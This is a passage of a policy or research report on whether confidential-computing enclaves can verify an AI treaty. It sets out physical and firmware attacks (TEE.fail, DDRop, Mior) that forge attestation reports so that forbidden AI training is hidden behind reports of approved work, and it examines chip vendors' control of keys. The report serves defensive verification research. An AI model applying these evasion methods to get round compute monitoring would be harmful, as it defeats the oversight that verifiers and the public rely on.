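| Vendor's position | Out of scope | Already excluded by both vendors | In scope, with firmware fixes |

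### TEE.fail and Intel's signing key

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, investigated whether hobbyists could afford a physical attack on a modern server. They kept the cost of the equipment below $1,000 by buying second-hand. They needed control of the server's operating system and enough time beside the machine to attach the equipment.

The equipment only observed the traffic. Because the servers' memory encryption is deterministic, the team could work out secret values from repeated ciphertexts. Two interposer attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. KU Leuven put the cost of the Battering RAM device at under 50 euros. TEE.fail showed that interposer attacks also work on DDR5, which current servers use.

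The most valuable secret was a key that Intel certifies for each server. SGX and TDX both use it to certify the keys that sign the server's attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a server that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the highest status. They could then make their own signing keys outside any enclave and sign reports with any contents they chose, on any computer.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. It also describes a forged TDX report that passed Intel's verification with the top rating even though its measurements were nonsensical. A careful verifier would have rejected that report because the measurements matched no known program, but a forger could just as easily have copied an approved program's measurements and passed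 every check.

Chuang and colleagues tried their forgeries on working applications. One was BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. It runs in TDX so that users don't have to trust the operators. The team showed that an operator could steal BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users' pending transactions without detection. This is close to the situation in a treaty, because the operator is the cheat and profits only while everyone else believes the reports.

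### Passing Nvidia's attestation without an enclave

Nvidia's accelerators have their own attestation keys, which TEE.fail did not extract. But an accelerator's report describes that chip's state, while software on the main processor decides what the chip works on. The researchers explain in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that Nvidia's design relies on a confidential virtual machine on the processor as its trust anchor. Once they could forge the processor's report, they could run work on accelerators outside any enclave and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

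TEE.fail also shows that an attacker could present an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. The paper demonstrates both results on dstack, a toolkit for running applications inside TDX. The two test applications were a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model.

This is probably the most damaging of TEE.fail's results for AI verification. A prover could send reports of an approved model answering users' requests while its accelerators trained a forbidden one. A verifier with a register of every accelerator could notice if two servers presented the same chip's report. But even a genuine report from the right accelerator would not show what the accelerator was computing, because that evidence has to come from the processor.

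Protecting the signing key better would not stop every attack. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, without forging an attestation. They read a key out of one machine's enclave and used it to get the master key that the whole network shares. In a treaty, the same approach could expose a verifier's secret safety tests.

The result was narrower on AMD's Zen 5 processors, where the team recovered a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine rather than the chip's own attestation key. AMD's option for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor did not prevent this.

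### The vendors' response to TEE.fail

Intel thanked Chuang and colleagues in its announcement, listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms, and repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail that it had given to Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025).

Intel did act against one consequence of TEE.fail, an automated bot the researchers had set up to issue fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists, which name the keys verifiers should stop accepting, so that the bot's reports would fail verification. Each verifier had to download the new list, and a sample checking tool that came with the bot kept accepting the forgeries because it used an old copy.

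Revocation worked here because the researchers used the key in public. A prover who wanted to stay hidden would use a stolen key only for reports the verifier already expected, so Intel would have no reason to revoke it.

### DDRop and the forged measurement

For DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, built an interposer that blocks selected writes to memory instead of just reading its contents. The old value stays in memory and, without freshness protection, the processor accepts it as current. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

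The parts for one DDRop device cost $159 when the team ordered enough for ten, not counting research and assembly. Someone has to visit the server once to install it, which takes minutes. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and startup firmware can then do the rest in software. DDRop runs at full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which a watchful customer might have noticed.

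On TDX, the team used the missing writes to gain access to memory that only Intel's trusted TDX module should control. They started a virtual machine running software of their choice and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. When this machine requested an attestation, the TDX module returned a valid report containing the false measurement.

Unlike TEE.fail's forgery, this one takes no key out of the processor, so Intel has no leaked key to find and revoke. The report comes from a genuine machine and carries a genuine signature. A list of approved machines would not help either if the prover had installed the device in one of them.

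DDRop also threatens other people's virtual machines. In TDX's default integrity mode, the team could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in clear text. They then restored the original data, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. Each attempt to switch on debug mode has a 50% chance of success.

TDX's stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, blocks this attack on a victim's machine. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker produces that by tampering with a machine that runs under the attacker's own key. A cloud customer mainly fears theft, so the stronger mode helps them a good deal. A treaty verifier could require this mode to protect its secret tests against DDRop, but could still be given forged reports.

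De Meulemeester and colleagues found that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's processors, but they report forged attestation only for TDX. They informed Intel and AMD before publishing. Both vendors' documents already excluded this kind of attack from their threat models.

Inspectors might be more likely to find DDRop than TEE.fail. The DDRop device has to stay in the server during the attack, so someone who opened the machine then could find an extra board. A prover who used TEE.fail could extract the key, remove the equipment and keep forging reports elsewhere. To find DDRop, inspectors might still have to examine the memory modules themselves, since De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could swap in modified ones before delivery.

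### Mior, within AMD's stated scope

XCA's *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. Vendors never promised to stop TEE.fail or DDRop, but they cannot say the same about Mior. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server, and AMD tells customers to trust neither. The attacker must also control a device such as a graphics card. AI servers already contain accelerator cards, so the operator might not have to add anything.

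AMD's security processor fills in SEV-SNP's table of page owners when the server starts. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack interfered with this step so that startup finished without an error but left part of the table uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections.

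In one test, the team enabled debugging on a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and changed the machine's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. That reliability would matter to a prover who must hide the attack, because a failed attempt could crash a server and raise suspicion. In another test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so AMD's security processor signed reports describing the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding switched on.

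The team ran the attack on one processor model, the EPYC 9135, from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not test them because they had no way to change the startup firmware on those machines.

The Hacker News reported that AMD's security-processor firmware fix for Mior was dated 12 August, three months before the attack became public, and that AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers have to get the platform firmware from their server's maker, so some machines were probably still vulnerable when the attack was published.

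### Related attacks on AMD

Mior is the latest in a series of attacks on how SEV-SNP starts up and how its parts communicate. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misled the same security processor by redirecting traffic inside the chip, and could also read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that the hypervisor could change how the security processor's requests reach memory and make the processor write values the attacker had chosen. Another attack, Staleus, works every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors that XCA tested, and needs neither physical access nor any particular program in the victim's virtual machine.

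These attacks suggest that AMD's security processor is hard to isolate from an untrusted host, because the processor reaches memory through connections that the host can partly configure.

AMD's response to Fabricked also reflects well on its patching. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed the attack in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fix for its EPYC 9005 processors to 26 November 2025, more than four months earlier, so customers who installed that firmware release were protected before the attack became public. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* credits the same release with fixing another flaw that Schlüter and Shinde had reported.

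They were vulnerable to Mior, a separate flaw that was also exploitable on firmware from before the Fabricked fix. An operator who had found Mior independently could therefore have used it before and after that fix, until AMD learned of it from the ETH Zurich team.

Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, reads secrets but does not forge reports. *SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovered data that a confidential virtual machine had left in the processor's cache. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key from a test machine, though they had changed that machine's software to pause while the key was within reach. They expect a real attacker could instead advance the victim step by step until the key appeared. AMD released microcode for Skyfall in August and planned platform firmware for November.

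### What changes when the operator is a state

For an ordinary criminal, the hardest part of TEE.fail or DDRop is getting physical access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three possible routes: a data-centre insider, tampering in the supply chain, and access compelled by a government. A state that runs the data centre can have its own technicians install the attack equipment during normal maintenance. If a private company owns the machines, the state may be able to order it to cooperate.

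The state can also practise on identical servers with no inspector present. DDRop's debug attack succeeds 50% of the time, so five independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of at least one success. Practice could show the state whether the failed attempts leave anything a verifier might notice. The state might also be able to run tests that academics cannot. The Mior team had no way to change the startup firmware of older AMD machines, but a government with influence over a server manufacturer could probably get one.

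Violations large enough to matter would require little equipment. Suppose a prover with 10,000 AI chips, eight per server, wants to divert 1% of them. It would have to falsify the reports of 13 servers. The parts for DDRop would cost about $2,100, at $159 per device. Extracting 13 keys with TEE.fail, at 15 minutes per key, would take a little over three hours, plus the time to set up the equipment at each server. One key would be enough if the verifier did not check which server each report came from.

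Checking more of the resulting reports would not help, because s in the sampling formula would be zero. The verifier would need evidence that does not depend on the compromised processor.

Some blockchain networks get such evidence by running the same work on machines that belong to several operators. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that one honest operator is enough to reveal a false result. The approach works poorly inside one country, since its government might control all the operators. It also makes secrets less safe, because a secret could leak from any operator that holds it.

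The prover could also use any of the three attacks to try to read the verifier's secret safety tests. If it succeeded and prepared a model to pass them, the enclave would accurately report a pass.

### Guards, patches and the lack of known victims

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers, whose likely attackers would have to enter a guarded building for an uncertain reward, but it is weak evidence about whether states have used such attacks or would use them to cheat on a treaty. KU Leuven says that an attacker could carry out Battering RAM "without leaving any trace", so a competent attacker using a similar method might never be discovered. States also haven't had a treaty-related reason to forge attestation reports, because no AI treaty yet depends on them.

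The best commercial defence is physical security. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The essay also quotes a former Google employee who argued that a single whistleblower could destroy the business of a cloud company that stole from its customers.

In a treaty, the guards work for the prover, so this defence fails unless someone else controls the guards, seals or cameras. Some risk of whistleblowing remains, because anyone who takes part in the cheating might reveal it. But tampering with 13 servers would need only a small team, and a government can choose people it trusts and punish those who talk.

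Patching helps a verifier more. Vendors fix flaws that fall within their stated scope, as AMD did with Mior. Intel (2026) released firmware updates in August for flaws in the TDX module that could expose data or give an attacker extra privileges. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked lists the minimum firmware versions that a patched machine's attestation should show. A verifier could therefore refuse reports from unpatched machines, even though the prover installs the updates.

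This works only if the prover cannot forge the version number. AMD makes that difficult by deriving each signing key from a secret seed in the chip and the firmware version, so old firmware cannot sign as new firmware. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the seed from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Anyone with that seed can calculate the signing key for any version and make an unpatched machine appear patched. A verifier would have to exclude Milan processors or find other evidence about them.

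Patches don't protect existing chips against TEE.fail or DDRop. Patching also depends on someone reporting the flaw. Researchers told the vendors about these attacks months before publishing them, but a state that found a similar flaw would have strong reason to keep it secret.

Even a prompt and effective patch protects only future reports. A cloud customer can install it, replace any exposed keys and continue, but a treaty verifier must also decide whether to trust the reports it accepted before the patch. If a training run took four months and the flaw became known in the fifth, the prover may already have the forbidden model, and the verifier cannot tell from the old reports whether they were genuine.

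## The chip vendor's keys and why a rival state would doubt them

Even if engineers closed every gap that TEE.fail, DDRop and Mior exploited, so that a server's operator could no longer obtain a false report from it, the verifier would still depend on the chip vendor. The vendor decides which keys belong to genuine chips, which firmware those chips accept, and which chips are no longer trusted. Gloria Z considers this dependence the biggest open question about using enclaves to verify a treaty.

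### From a secret in the chip to the vendor's root key

The chip creates a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key does not identify its owner, so the vendor issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to one of its chips. The key that signed the certificate needs a certificate too, and this chain of certificates ends at a root key that verifiers accept without further proof.

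AMD's chain of keys is the easiest to follow. During manufacture, AMD stores a secret in each processor by setting microscopic fuses. The chip's security processor combines this secret with its firmware version to derive an attestation key, and signs reports with it. An AMD signing key certifies the attestation key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. To check a report, a verifier downloads these certificates from AMD, using the chip identifier and firmware version in the report. AMD can certify the key for a new firmware version without contacting the chip, so it presumably keeps a copy of the secret or of something derived from it.

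Intel's chain has an extra link. Intel generates a secret for each processor at its own facility, burns it into the chip and keeps a copy. Servers with several processors also generate shared keys when they first start together, and register them with Intel. The machine derives a certification key from its secrets and firmware version, and Intel issues a certificate for it. This key, the kind that TEE.fail extracted, certifies a separate attestation key that an Intel-written enclave creates on the machine.

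Nvidia has published much less. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the H100's design partly by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. Nvidia burns a unique device key into each chip, and only one internal security processor can read it. The chip derives an attestation key from its built-in identity, and a chain of five certificates links that key to Nvidia's root. The team could not establish which internal processor produces the attestation, because an Nvidia talk and the company's patents named different ones. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to security, since Nvidia's design trusts both processors. But a rival state that wanted to inspect the circuit producing the attestation would first have to find out which processor it was.

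| | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the chip's secret | Intel, at its own facility; servers with several processors add shared keys | AMD, at manufacture | Nvidia, at manufacture |
| Does the vendor keep a copy? | Yes, of the secret behind attestation | Presumably, in some form | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Who certifies the chip | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
| Who signs the firmware | Intel | AMD | Nvidia |
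| How revocation works | Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates and rates each firmware version | AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates; verifiers set a minimum firmware version | Nvidia runs an online service that verifiers query |

### What the vendor's powers allow

Anyone who copies a chip's secret during manufacture can later sign as that chip from any computer. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists four assumptions that enclave users must make: the vendor designed the chip as it claims, the factory built it to that design, nobody kept a copy of the secret, and nobody with physical access can extract it cheaply. The TEE.fail attack undermined the last assumption. The other three concern the vendor and its factory, where a single malicious employee could compromise a part that goes into many products.

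A party that controls certification can forge an attestation report without a chip. It can generate a key pair on a laptop, issue a certificate stating that the key belongs to a new processor, and sign a report with any measurement it likes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, warns that nothing in the attestation protocol would stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from doing this together. The survey adds that the two could not necessarily decrypt the contents of an enclave that was already running. That is more reassuring to a cloud customer whose data is already in a genuine enclave than to a treaty verifier, who fears false reports and might send secret safety tests to a fake enclave.

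Control of firmware signing is harder to notice. When an H100 starts, a small security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the chip's control firmware before launching it. This stops the operator from loading altered firmware, but the chip will accept anything Nvidia signs. *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's security processor generates the encryption key for each confidential virtual machine and signs the machine's reports. Altered firmware on that processor could leak the keys or report a false measurement. AMD's reports identify this firmware by its version number, so AMD could in principle sign two different programs under the same number, and a verifier could not tell them apart.

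Google's security team found in 2024 that AMD's processors checked microcode signatures with a method that outsiders could defeat, so an administrator could load microcode that AMD had never approved. In Google's demonstration, altered microcode made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Software that relied on that instruction for its encryption keys would have produced keys an attacker could guess. ANSSI cites the flaw as an example of weak cryptography undermining attestation. AMD has issued a fix, but someone with AMD's real signing key would not need such a flaw to load altered microcode.

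Revocation gives the vendor power over chips it has already sold. If it revokes a chip's certificate or downgrades a firmware version, verifiers who follow its lists will reject the chip's reports, though the chip will keep working. But if a treaty allowed only chips with valid reports to run, a vendor could put a rival's whole data centre out of compliance by editing a list. It could also leave a key on the trusted list after learning that a friendly government had extracted it. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

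### One stolen key or a misused root

Someone who steals one chip's key can sign only as that chip. If a verifier learns of the theft, the vendor can revoke the key without affecting any other chip. In the earlier example, a prover with 10,000 AI chips wanted to divert 100. If each chip has its own key and the verifier records which chip signed which report, the prover needs the keys of all 100, and each theft risks discovery.

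With the vendor's root key, the prover could create certificates for 100 or 100,000 nonexistent chips in an afternoon. Each would have a unique identifier and no history of problems. The vendor could not revoke the false certificates without knowing which they were. Revoking the root would invalidate the reports of every genuine chip that depends on it. The vendor could then use its own records to issue new certificates to the genuine chips, but a verifier who suspected the vendor would have no reason to trust those records.

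Vendors guard their root keys closely, and outsiders would probably find it much harder to steal one than to extract a single chip's key. That protection does not help if the vendor itself uses the key, or if its government orders it to.

### Why commercial customers accept the vendor

Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". This is usually a good trade for a bank that rents a confidential virtual machine. AMD has thousands of other customers and little to gain from the bank's data, and it could lose much of its server business if evidence emerged that it had forged even one report. The bank also has contracts and can seek damages in court.

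The bank gets a further benefit because the chip vendor and the cloud company are separate. ANSSI notes that a customer can avoid trusting the cloud company only if it does not collude with the manufacturer. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for analysing users' data inside enclaves, builds on the same separation. Its privacy claims hold if either the chip maker's guarantees hold or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. As an illustration, suppose that the chip maker has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the rest of the platform a 1 in 20 chance. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability

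1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000.

If one government can order both companies to cooperate, the failures are no longer independent. The chance that both fail is then at least the chance that the government gives the order and both companies obey.

### Why a state may not

Governments have tried to compel companies to sign software. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by writing a special version of its software, which the phone would accept only if Apple signed it. Apple refused and fought the order in open court, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. A large company's resistance to its own government offers some reassurance, but an order in an intelligence case might be secret, and a rival state would then not know whether the company had resisted.

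Governments have also secretly used equipment makers. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence owned Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold weakened encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

Damages would not compensate a state for a rival's secret military advantage, and no court has authority that both governments would accept in such a case. The vendor's reputation also gives less protection, because a company that might lose foreign customers if caught helping its government might also be prosecuted at home for refusing.

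In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully", and that America's national security comes first. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on Nvidia's root key should take this into account, although Huang was discussing export controls and his testimony is not evidence that Nvidia has forged a report for anyone.

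### American chips in China and Huawei chips under US inspection

The danger depends on whether the vendor's government is inspecting or being inspected. If American inspectors were checking reports from Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, they could have some confidence in the certificate chain, because China would probably find it hard to get false certificates from Nvidia. They would still have to worry that China had extracted keys from the chips.

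China would worry about the United States using Nvidia against it. Nvidia could sign firmware that copied Chinese models or revoke the chips' certificates during a crisis. If Nvidia or its factory had kept copies of the chips' secrets, the United States could also forge a report showing that the data centre had run a banned program. China could not disprove such a report from the signature alone. For the same reason, China could dismiss a genuine report of a violation as an American forgery, and a third country would struggle to tell which side was right.

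Now suppose the data centre uses Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and Huawei controls their keys and firmware. The vendor then answers to the prover's government. Huawei could certify chips that do not exist, and an ordinary server, which can produce thousands of signatures a second, could sign reports for all of them. The real chips could then be used for a secret training run. Huawei could also sign firmware that reported an approved program whatever the chip was running. Valid signatures would therefore tell American inspectors almost nothing about what the real chips were doing.

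Chinese inspectors at an American data centre with Nvidia chips would have the same problem. Gloria Z concludes that a treaty probably could not rely only on vendors based in one country. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips, and warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

| Chips and location | Inspectors | What the inspectors fear from the vendor | What the operator's government fears from the vendor |
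|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | American | Little beyond errors and rogue employees | Hostile firmware, revocation, forged evidence of a violation |
| Huawei chips in China | American | Invented chips, false measurements, firmware that hides work | Little |
| Nvidia chips in the United States | Chinese | Invented chips, false measurements, firmware that hides work | Little |

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

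These suspicions became public in 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 AI chip and to provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It did not identify a particular flaw in the H20.

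Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote access or control. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a company blog post and opposed adding such features in future. He argued that any hidden control would be a weakness for hackers to find. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found flaws.

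The regulator's reference to American lawmakers had a basis. Reuters had reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, was planning a bill to track exported AI chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster wanted these functions and thought them possible, but his proposal was for future rules and is not evidence that the H20 already had them.

In the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to pause work on it. China had other reasons for this, including its wish to build up its own chip industry, so the security complaint may not have been the main one.

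Even if Nvidia's denial is true, much of the problem remains. Nvidia can sign new firmware and certify or revoke chips without a backdoor, because these abilities are openly documented parts of its design. Outsiders also have no good way to check the denial, since most of the components behind Nvidia's confidential mode are closed, as Gu and colleagues found. Publishing more of the firmware would help, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the chips ran the published code and that the circuits matched the published design.

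### Chip location checks in Congress

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, about two months before the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the bill responds to smuggling, which the small US export-control agency has struggled to police.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) offered several ways to confirm a chip's location. Auditors could visit periodically, or an American-headquartered company that controlled the chips could certify that none were missing. A third option was an electronic check, or "ping", in which the chip replies to a message from a trusted server at a known place. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot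 be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

A ping can help verify a chip's location only if the reply must come from that chip, which would normally mean the chip signs it with its private key. If someone had extracted that key, a computer near the server could answer for a chip on another continent. Such a location check would share some of attestation's weaknesses.

The draft did not require a kill switch. It prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The draft postponed decisions on more invasive measures, including slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Chinese officials could reasonably point out that this doesn't rule the measures out.

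The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives privately reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. It has since acknowledged some tracking ability in Huang's testimony, which describes Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has deployed to help detect smuggling.

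The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. In the committee's announcement, one supporter praised it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. By July, Senate negotiators planned to put it into the annual defence bill with two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks.

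That plan gained ground in December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill. The location requirement was close to becoming law, but as of 4 December Congress had not released the final bill.

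The same package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while the US government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case. If the ban leads Chinese companies to buy from Huawei instead, more of the chips that American inspectors would one day have to check would carry a Chinese vendor's keys.

### Registering every chip with both parties

The two governments could partly remedy this by keeping their own register of chips instead of relying on the vendor's word about which chips exist. When a data centre opens, inspectors from both sides could go from server to server and send each chip a random number to sign. Both governments would record the chip's public key and location. The verifier would then accept only reports signed with a key in the register, whatever certificates the vendor issued.

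Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, propose a similar public list for cloud customers, based on the unique identifier of each Intel processor. They point out that altering an identifier would require Intel's involvement, which they count as a useful separation of interests. That separation would be less useful for Huawei chips in China, where the vendor and the operator answer to the same government.

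If Huawei certified 100 processors that did not exist, a register would expose them because their keys would not be on it. The verifier would also notice if the prover replaced a registered chip with an unregistered one. The register could protect the prover too, because the two governments could agree to keep accepting a registered chip even if its vendor revoked the certificate. They would then need their own procedure for removing keys that had really leaked.

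Intel, and presumably AMD, could use its own records to copy a registered chip's key and sign reports as that chip. A government that obtained those records could do the same. A cooperative vendor could give a prover the keys of all 100 diverted chips at once, and the verifier would still receive 10,000 valid reports from 10,000 registered keys.

| False or missing evidence | Would the register expose it? |
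|---|---|
| The vendor certifies a chip that does not exist | Yes |
| The prover replaces a registered chip with an unregistered one | Yes, if the verifier expects regular reports from every registered chip |
| Someone signs with a key extracted from a registered chip | No |
| The vendor signs with its own copy of a registered chip's secret | No |
| A registered chip runs vendor-signed firmware that reports a false measurement | No |
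| The operator tricks a registered chip into signing a false measurement, as in DDRop and Mior | No |
| The prover runs a hidden data centre whose chips nobody registered | No, because those chips send no reports |

AMD's attestation key changes with each firmware version, so the register would need a new key for every chip after each update. If the verifier accepted AMD's certificate as proof that the new key belonged to the same chip, it would be trusting the vendor again. Inspectors could avoid this by visiting after each update to record the new keys, but a data centre with thousands of servers might then be slow to install urgent security fixes.

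A state might also object to giving its rival a list of all its AI chips. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a machine could show that it belongs to a particular cloud company, without identifying the company, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. In a treaty, a chip could similarly prove that its key was in the register without revealing which key it was. But the verifier would then need a way to tell whether 10,000 proofs came from 10,000 chips or from one. Each proof could include a fixed pseudonym for its chip, so the verifier could count the chips without identifying them.

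Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over more keys. For example, the two governments could require a second signature from a chip made in the other country, so that neither vendor could produce an acceptable report alone. The second chip would need its own evidence of what the first was computing, or it would only be countersigning an unverified claim. Either side could also block the system by withholding its signature.

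Gloria Z also raises the possibility of using a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny accidental differences between chips. The vendor would then not need to generate or install the secret. If inspectors recorded the public key directly from the chip, they would not need the vendor's certificate either. Both sides would still have to inspect the circuit closely enough to be sure it did not also send the secret to someone else.

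## Private AI services as the most demanding commercial use of enclaves

A company that runs a private AI service promises that it cannot read what its users type, even though it wrote the software and operates the machines. Users who want to check this promise have to treat the company as a possible attacker. A treaty verifier would be in a similar position, because the prover writes the software and operates the machines.

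Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI models, so the company's servers have to decrypt the prompts. Meta faced this problem when it wanted to offer AI summaries of WhatsApp chats. Only the people in a chat can read its messages, but the model that summarises them runs on Meta's servers.

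### Designs from Apple, Google, Meta and Anthropic

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, Meta described WhatsApp's Private Processing in April 2025, and Google introduced Private AI Compute that November. Gloria Z finds that the designs of these services follow a consistent pattern. The user's device checks an attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The company publishes its software, or a record of it, so outsiders can look for anything that would leak the user's data.

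Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia accelerators, so it could produce a false attestation report only by exploiting a flaw or getting help from another company. Apple's servers run on Apple's own chips, so one company controls both the machines and the keys that certify them. This resembles the use of Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre. Apple offers some additional evidence about its hardware. According to Rezabek and colleagues, it relies on certification that the machines have not been tampered with and on sensors that detect physical access.

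Anthropic's document sets out design principles rather than describing a running service. It covers ways to hide the user's prompts, the model's weights or both from the company that hosts the machines. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, it suggests keeping the weights in enclaves from the start of training, so that even the model's owner cannot reach them directly. This could be useful in a treaty because a prover, which can normally run its own model anywhere, could not do so if the only copy of the weights were locked inside monitored enclaves. But the prover would still have the machines, so it might be able to extract the weights by physical attack.

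### A WhatsApp request from phone to reply

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025) describes the path of a request in detail. Hess, Hussain and colleagues wrote it for Trail of Bits, a security company that Meta hired to review the system before launch.

The phone first collects anonymous credentials from Meta. Each credential allows a limited number of requests, so Meta can prevent abuse without knowing who is making a request. The phone fetches them ahead of time because Meta might otherwise identify a user by matching when it issued a credential to when a request arrived.

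When the user asks for a summary, the phone sends encrypted data to a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's network address and forwards the data to Meta. Fastly can see which phone sent the data but cannot read it. Meta's gateway removes the outer layer of encryption, which exposes only a credential and a second encrypted connection. That connection ends inside a confidential virtual machine called the orchestrator.

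The orchestrator presents an attestation report while it sets up this connection with the phone. The phone checks the report's signature against AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and checks that the firmware is recent enough. It also requires a signed statement from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that the measurement appears in a public log of Meta's releases. If a check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending any messages.

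Otherwise the orchestrator receives the messages and passes them to another confidential virtual machine, where a language model writes the summary on an Nvidia H100. Another machine checks the summary's quality. The orchestrator verifies both machines' attestations and log entries before connecting to them, and the phone relies on the orchestrator for these checks. The summary returns to the phone by the same route. Meta designed the software not to store the messages afterwards.

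### Public logs and protection against targeting

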